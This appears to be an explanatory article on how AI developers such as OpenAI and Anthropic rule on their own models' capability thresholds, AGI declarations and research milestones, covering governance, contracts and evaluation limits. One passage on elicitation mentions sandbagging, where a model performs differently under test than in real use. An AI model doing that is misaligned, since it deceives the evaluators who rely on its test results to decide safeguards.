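# How AI developers certify the capability levels of their own systems

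## What self-certification means and who takes part in it

Self-certification is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's own judgment of what level of capability its system has reached. It does not require a certificate. The judgment usually comes from the company that built the system and may appear in a blog post, a technical report or a filing for investors.

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of its model GPT-6 Astra is a typical case. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met its "Critical" threshold, meaning that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had defined the threshold, run the tests and weighed the results. It had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and had then judged those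 safeguards good enough. It released the model two days later, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that third parties, rather than the developer itself, should ultimately decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. But it says there are no well-established organisations or procedures yet for outside review of the reports it publishes, and it calls its own use of reviewers an experiment.

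### Three kinds of ruling

A company may declare that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a declaration mainly affects contracts. For example, OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, its main early investor, long excluded any technology that OpenAI's board had judged to be AGI.

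A company may also place its models on an internal scale that managers use to describe how far research has come. OpenAI drew up one with five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Reaching a new level may change what executives tell staff and investors, but it does not require the company to do anything.

Findings about capability thresholds carry the most definite duties, at least in the written policies. A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached High, it must have adequate safeguards in place before release. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place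 during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it must get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model.

One of these rulings does not imply the others. A model might cross a narrow threshold in biology while falling far short of AGI, and a company could announce that it has reached a new level on its own capability scale without changing its safeguards.

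### The documents and the deciders

Companies base threshold rulings on a safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and names who decides. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. OpenAI now publishes a separate document on its legal duties but still treats its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

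The people who make decisions under such a policy hold different legal positions. A nonprofit board, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, directs an organisation that has no shareholders and must serve a stated mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). An officer with delegated authority is an employee whom the board or the chief executive has empowered to make certain decisions on the company's behalf. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), for example, approves decisions to develop or deploy models and decides how to interpret the policy.

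### From written threshold to published ruling

OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same stages in ruling on whether a model has reached a capability threshold: a written threshold, tests, a report, a recommendation, a decision, oversight and publication.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry describes a model that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. Staff first run automated tests, and for each test they set in advance the score that would make them suspect the model has reached the threshold. Slower studies may follow, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model or outside evaluators run laboratory trials.

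The results go into a report. OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research, and it recommends safeguards to match. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and some internal ones. Anthropic's policy does not place a committee between the drafters and the decision-makers. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the decision-makers receive both the draft and the criticism.

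Very few people make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides, and may accept or reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They answer two questions, whether the model has reached the capability level and whether the safeguards are adequate for that level. An outsider who accepts a company's answer to the first question may well dispute its answer to the second.

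Oversight mostly comes after the decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer share their decision with the company's board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose.

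Both companies then publish their results and reasoning, but may withhold parts. Outsiders can take part as testers before the decision or as reviewers after it, mostly at the company's invitation. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

### Why a test score does not settle the ruling

Under OpenAI's policy, test results inform the finding about a system's capability level, but the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score alone can't decide it.

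One reason is that the tests are proxies. Evaluators cannot let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works, so they measure related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A high score on a proxy can mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the training data may have included test material. The company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and also brought in experts.

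Proxy tests also stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them, because the results can no longer distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one well past it. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company had exhausted most of its autonomy tests and based its finding primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

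Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers did a poor job of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In an October 2024 entry, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. Its policy also permits replacing the measured score with a conservative upper estimate in cases of sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use.

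The wording of thresholds can also be hard to apply, because someone must decide how much help is "meaningful" or how many systems are "many". Numbers reduce this difficulty without removing it, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to meet that threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means a gain of about 81-fold in one year. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers could take the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is a different and probably easier condition. Someone must still judge whether it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than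 to extra staff or computing power.

### Ruling in, ruling out and the precautionary designation

A developer rules a model in when it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, and rules it out when it concludes that the model has not. Ruling a model out can require a margin. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Google DeepMind has ruled out Gemini 4 Argon under its own thresholds for automated AI research. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, reports that the company's documentation for the model marks those thresholds "not reached".

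Many models fall between the two. In a hypothetical example, a company has set a threshold that its model, Larch, would reach if it could significantly help a person with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. Larch scores 74% on an automated test, above the warning mark of 70% that the company had set, but falls short on a longer planning task. The company then recruits 40 volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Of the 20 who may use Larch, 11 succeed, compared with 7 of the 20 who have only a search engine.

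That is a gain of 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 50. The company therefore cannot tell whether Larch would be no use to a novice or a great deal of use. It would need about 180 volunteers in each group to narrow the uncertainty to 10 points either way, and it would still have to decide whether 20 points counts as "significant".

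A company in this position can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold because the company cannot rule this out. Larch's maker would put the stronger safeguards in place, release the model, go on testing, and relax the safeguards if the evidence later showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic made such a designation in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that as models approach a threshold "it takes longer to determine their status". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI has used similar language, describing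 a model it released in February 2026 as one it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, which commits it to the safeguards but does not quite commit it to the finding that the model reached that level.

Companies still need judgement when they take a precautionary approach. Anthropic, for example, had to rule out the need for the fourth level of safeguards before it could release Opus 4 with the third. Precaution is easiest when the next set of safeguards is ready to switch on. It is harder when the policy requires a halt, as OpenAI's did for Critical models until the company had set a standard for their safeguards. Giving a doubtful model the stricter rating then means stopping work on it, so the company has much more reason to choose the lower rating.

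Meanwhile, it has become harder to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but conceded that such findings now needed assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion, without pointing to any existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy allows it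 to count an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. FutureSearch, which was forecasting whether Anthropic would formally and publicly determine that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds, decided that the filing did not settle the question.

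## OpenAI's board and the power to declare AGI

For several years, OpenAI's nonprofit board could withhold a new system from Microsoft by ruling that the system was AGI. No public record shows the board making such a ruling. In September 2026 OpenAI's president said he believed AGI had arrived, but by then the two companies had removed most of the contract terms that would have given such a ruling effect.

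### Where the power came from

The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 defines AGI by the standard of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", but it names nobody to judge whether a system meets that standard. Writers often trace the board's power to declare AGI to the Charter, though the word "board" does not appear in it. The Charter also doesn't mention Microsoft, which had not yet invested. It was a statement of principles, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated it as news about the company's mission.

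One commitment in the Charter does depend on a judgment about AGI. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Someone at OpenAI would have to estimate those odds, but the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The commitment concerns a rival's progress, so it gives the board no power to declare that OpenAI has built AGI.

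The board's authority came from the company's legal structure. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors in return for capped profits. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI cited payouts to investors as an example of such a conflict. It did not mention rulings on AGI, though a ruling that takes technology away from an investor would seem to be such a conflict too.

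AGI became a boundary in a commercial deal when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In the same announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one human. This standard differs from the Charter's, since a system might reach expert level in a dozen sciences and still be worse than people at most paid jobs.

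The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI in nearly the same words as the Charter, but refers to a single system where the Charter has "systems".

By 2023 OpenAI had described the board's power on the "Our structure" page of its website. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, published that November, quotes the key sentence: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." OpenAI then repeated its definition of AGI and explained that such a system was excluded from its intellectual property licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft. The sentence that people usually have in mind comes from this page, not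 the Charter.

### How a declaration would have worked

If OpenAI's directors had determined that a system met the definition of AGI, the licence under which Microsoft used and sold OpenAI's models would not have covered that system. Suppose the board had ruled that a new model, Alder, was AGI. Microsoft could have kept selling Alder's predecessor to its cloud customers, because the licence still covered pre-AGI technology, but it would have had no right to offer Alder.

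Some later accounts describe a broader effect. Willison, for example, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, which would seem to include its rights to the older models. The structure page's wording supports only the narrower exclusion.

OpenAI did not explain on that page how the board would reach its decision. It listed no tests for a system to pass and no evidence the directors would need, set no quorum or required majority, and described no way for Microsoft to appeal. It also did not say what would happen to a smaller, cheaper model trained on Alder's answers, which might be much less capable than Alder but could not have existed without it.

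The definition would have given the directors limited help. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the answer could also depend on whether manual work counts. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better work than the average employee or than the best one. OpenAI had also written in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", as VentureBeat noted that year. If so, the directors would have had to choose one model in a series of gradual improvements and deny Microsoft that model and all later ones.

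The board then had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. A vote that split employees from outsiders would have been a tie, unless the rule about financial stakes had kept some directors from voting. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the board consulted outside experts and stakeholders, but did not say that the board had to consult them before ruling on AGI.

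Suzy Fulton, who provides legal services to start-ups, told VentureBeat that it would be "unusual" in many circumstances for a board to decide when AGI has been reached. She thought OpenAI's case was different because its nonprofit board owed its duty to the mission of safe and beneficial AGI, while a for-profit board serves investors. She also considered it a safeguard that most directors were independent and held no equity. Asked whether this was the right design, she said that people might not know until the board made its decision.

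Anthony Casey, a professor at the University of Chicago Law School, also found the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle. A company may reserve particular questions for its board, he said, and corporate law generally requires directors to oversee matters critical to the company's mission.

Casey expected more trouble over the consequences. He said that nonprofits that own for-profit companies, of which the Hershey Trust is the best known, own them outright, so no minority shareholder can object when the mission comes before profit. Microsoft was an outside investor, and its interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's. Casey said that managers must put profit first by default, though courts give them broad discretion. Microsoft could have agreed that OpenAI owed it no such duty, but Casey doubted it would have. OpenAI's structure page does suggest some concession, stating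 that Microsoft had accepted a request to leave AGI technology and its governance to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". VentureBeat did not have the full operating agreement, so Casey could not say how a court would have treated that promise.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked US regulators to investigate OpenAI, objected to debating who should declare AGI. She argued that the debate lends legitimacy to the claim that AGI is possible. That may be a good reason for the public to ask OpenAI other questions, but Microsoft could not easily ignore the issue because its rights depended on the board's ruling, even if the concept was unsound.

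The board's membership changed soon afterwards. By the time CryptoSlate quoted the structure page, the directors had removed Altman as chief executive. He later returned. Of the six directors who held the power in early November 2023, only he and D'Angelo are on the OpenAI Foundation's board today.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the companies added a financial definition of AGI to their agreement. The technology publication The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

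The Decoder's later article *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which also draws on The Information, describes the profit test as an addition to the 2019 clause, called "Sufficient AGI". This would mean the board could have declared AGI under either the original definition or the profit test, rather than only under the profit test, as the earlier account reported. The later account is more detailed, but the companies have not publicly explained how the two definitions were related.

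The amount seems to have been based on what investors were due, not on an estimate of what AGI would earn. Microsoft's share of the maximum was $92 billion in 2023, according to The Decoder. The same figure came up in Musk's lawsuit, when his lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo. GeekWire reported that in the memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times a total investment of $13 billion.

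This test made some sense as a contract term, because investors had a weaker claim to OpenAI's later technology once the company could pay them everything they were entitled to. But it was a poor measure of capability. A company with a fairly ordinary system could pass if it had an enormous number of customers, and one with a much more capable system could fail if competition kept prices low.

The board had only to determine that the company's AI was capable of generating the profits, not that OpenAI had already earned them. The directors would therefore have been ruling on a forecast of sales, costs and competition. Microsoft had to approve their method, so it could have delayed the ruling, but OpenAI's board would still have made the decision under this test.

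By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in dispute over the clause. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. According to The Decoder, Altman suggested that AGI was close. Nadella called this hype and proposed a different test, whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year. The companies discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold. Microsoft's contract reportedly barred it from building its own AGI until 2030. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI before then, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's AGI while still being forbidden to develop a replacement.

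### The expert panel

The companies settled the dispute that autumn. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Nothing in the announcement allowed the panel to open a case itself, so if OpenAI did not declare AGI when a system met the definition, the panel would have nothing to verify. OpenAI also wrote that the declaration would come from "OpenAI", without specifying whether the board would still make it.

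Under the new agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, with safety guardrails. This removed the main consequence of declaring AGI described on the 2023 structure page. Microsoft could have kept using Alder after the board declared it to be AGI.

Several other terms still depended on AGI. Until AGI, Microsoft's licence was exclusive, and its cloud service, Azure, had the exclusive right to host the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI; The Decoder had put the share at 20%. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft supported the restructuring in return for these and other terms, and it gained the freedom to pursue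 AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above what developers were then using to train leading models.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one. A panel was a reasonable response, provided neither company controlled it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the two companies would appoint the panel themselves and had not disclosed its members, its criteria, or even their definition of AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they did not share a definition or a timeline.

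When a contract depends on an uncertain event, other industries tie it to something easier to observe. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. These bonds have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place, which leave less to argue about than the insurance industry's total losses. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether US regulators approve a treatment by a certain date. Approval is a matter of judgment, but the regulator already exists and neither company appoints it. The AGI panel would have had to apply a disputed definition without a measurable trigger or an established procedure that outsiders could inspect.

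In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that OpenAI's new funding and partners, including Amazon, had not changed their agreement (OpenAI, 2026). They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they published neither. The 2019 contract became public later that year through the court case, but it cannot show which definition the companies were using by February 2026, because they had renegotiated at least twice since signing it.

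### Payments independent of progress

The February assurance held until 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

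OpenAI did not mention AGI or the expert panel in the announcement. Outside observers took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. Willison called the clause dead, as did Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* said the phrase apparently referred to the clause, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone.

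A declaration of AGI would almost certainly no longer affect the payments or the exclusive rights. OpenAI now owes Microsoft a share of its revenue whatever its systems can do, and the exclusive licence has already ended. The effect on Microsoft's access to research methods is less certain. Under the October 2025 terms, that access would have ended before 2030 if the panel had verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April, OpenAI described only the licence for models and products, and it did not mention the limits on Microsoft's computing power. If either provision is still in force, a formal declaration could affect what Microsoft may do.

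### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At a briefing for reporters on 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said, "I think it might be about this model," and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

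He was more tentative in other remarks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and reasonable to name Astra as the first AGI model. He said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. Only days before, Altman had dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing. In August 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term".

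Brockman presented his claim as his own belief, not as a ruling by the board. He chaired the board in 2023 but is no longer a director. Neither Fried nor Forlini reported that the board had voted or that OpenAI had sent a declaration to the expert panel. OpenAI's *Our structure* page once described the board's power, but in November 2026 it mentioned AGI only in the mission statement. It did not say who determines that OpenAI has built AGI or whether AGI is excluded from Microsoft's licence. The page does not show whether the board gave up the power or OpenAI only stopped describing it.

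The evidence presented at the launch would not have been enough for a board to decide whether Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI. Brockman mostly emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. OpenAI also published high benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced set of tools and 66% with the standard set, according to Forlini. Directors would have had to decide which score to use and how success at such puzzles relates to most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the Charter's definition beside the company's claim that Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, but reported no measurement of Astra against that definition.

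Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and verification would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement. By September 2026, Brockman could talk about AGI without risking either outcome. Franzen reported that OpenAI planned to offer Astra through Microsoft's cloud as well as Amazon's. Under the rule on the 2023 structure page, Microsoft's licence would not have covered Astra if it had been declared AGI.

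If the board declared AGI now, the announced terms of Microsoft's licence to models and products would stay the same, as would OpenAI's payments, though the research rights and the computing limits might change. A declaration would not automatically bring in new safety measures, because OpenAI ties those to the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The company reserved Astra's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers because of the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity, not because of Brockman's remarks about AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI still promises to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, but it sets no procedure or deadline that a declaration would trigger.

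## OpenAI's internal levels and research milestones

OpenAI's leaders also measure progress without ruling on whether the company has reached AGI. In July 2024 they presented a five-level scale to staff, and in October 2025 they set two goals, with target dates, for automating the company's own research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first.

### Five levels, from chatbots to organisations

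Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI wrote the scale and shared it with employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, published two days later, described it as a work in progress. OpenAI planned to gather comments from employees, investors and its board, and might then adjust the levels. The board still had the power to declare AGI at that time, but it was only one of several groups OpenAI would consult on this scale.

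Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each level in a few words. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed these definitions, and the table shows them beside the descriptions in Bloomberg's article.

| Level | Name | Short definition | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
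| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | The same |

The two versions do not always describe the same ability. One describes Level 4 as a system that aids invention, which might only mean searching old patents for a human inventor. The other describes a system that comes up with innovations itself. A model could therefore reach Level 4 under the first wording but not the second.

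Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. At the same meeting, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, they demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4 that they thought showed some human-like reasoning. Neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported any test or pass mark for reaching a level, or anyone who would decide whether a model had reached it. Axios suspected that AI companies were just moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since human-level problem-solving may be as hard to define as AGI.

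The scale does not include AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or a later level not yet listed. The answer mattered because the board could still have excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. Because the scale was not linked to the board's decision, executives could report progress on it without coming any closer to a ruling that affected the contract. Goldman also thought that being on the verge of Level 2 suited OpenAI because it showed that the company was neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead.

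### Altman's claim about Level 2

In September 2024, OpenAI unveiled o1, a model that plans its approach before it answers. A week later, on 18 September, Altman said at an event in San Francisco that o1's reasoning was taking the company from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2. He said the move had taken a while, but that Level 2 would make Level 3 possible "relatively quickly".

Axios reported the remarks in *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), which mentions no test result that Altman offered in support. He compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and told the audience to expect large improvements. At the unveiling he had called o1 "still flawed, still limited". His claim about the level would be hard to disprove, because OpenAI had not published where Level 2 starts or where its beginning stage ends.

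OpenAI had also given o1 a safety rating of "medium risk". The company judged that o1 would not help a novice create a weapon from scratch but could make the work easier for someone who already knew the subject. An outside tester could at least try to check this more definite finding with a controlled trial.

### What testers would have to agree on

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing's approach to a similar problem. Turing thought "intelligent" was poorly defined, so he instead proposed testing whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. OpenAI has not published a test of this kind for its levels.

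Level 3 shows how much work that would take. In Bloomberg's wording, it covers systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Before two testers could agree that a model had reached it, they would have to settle at least these points:

- Whether "several days" means the time the system runs or the time a person would need for the same work, and how many days are enough.
- Which actions count. Reading web pages for three days is much easier to do safely than spending money or sending messages in the user's name.
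- How often the user may step in to correct the system or approve its next move.
- What equipment the system may have, including its tools, its budget and any other agents working alongside it.
- Which tasks to set, who judges the results, and what share of them the system must complete.

Suppose two testers give a model called Rowan 50 office projects that would each take a person three working days. Rowan finishes 31 without help, finishes another 9 after one correction from the user, and fails the other 10. Both testers set the pass mark at 75%. The tester who allows one correction scores Rowan at 40 out of 50, or 80%, and places it at Level 3, while the tester who allows none scores it at 31 out of 50, or 62%, and does not. If Rowan spent only five hours on each project, someone who reads "several days" as running time would say neither tester had tested for Level 3.

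### A research intern by September 2026

The research milestones are easier to check than the levels because they have dates. Altman announced them on a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the same dates, according to The Information.

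By March 2026, Heaven (2026) had described the intern more fully in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", including jobs that an experienced researcher would need a few days to finish. This time frame had been public for months, so OpenAI did not invent it to fit the results. But OpenAI had replaced "autonomous" with "under human direction". An intern can be both if a supervisor chooses the task and then leaves the intern to do it, but the later wording also covers a system that needs correcting along the way.

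OpenAI did not name a person or committee that made the finding. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) pointed out that the post also had no named author. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself, and that its evidence was mostly about spending.

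Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Both figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work.

That last figure counts the hours that OpenAI's agents ran, although Kahn described it as more than three days of research output. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each uses 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, even if the agents produce nothing useful. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, also cautioned against reading the number as extra researchers.

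Other figures come closer to measuring results. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding help sessions.

The most relevant evidence is how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, excluded uncertain cases, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI discussed no results for tasks lasting a few days, though its definition of the intern includes them, and it did not state what success rate an intern would need.

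OpenAI (2026) published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase may not come entirely from better models.

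The rates also differed greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The single label "intern" covers both kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still regarded humans as "central to AI development".

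OpenAI's September post gave no figures for human interns, who also need help, so it doesn't show whether a 35% success rate is low for an intern. The closest to a direct comparison came in July, when Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. That is one researcher's preference, though he was well placed to judge.

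OpenAI's claim is believable under its own definition, which allows human direction and requires no minimum success rate. The figures clearly show that researchers give agents a lot of work and that agents have become better at it. They provide much less support for the part of the definition about tasks lasting a few days.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

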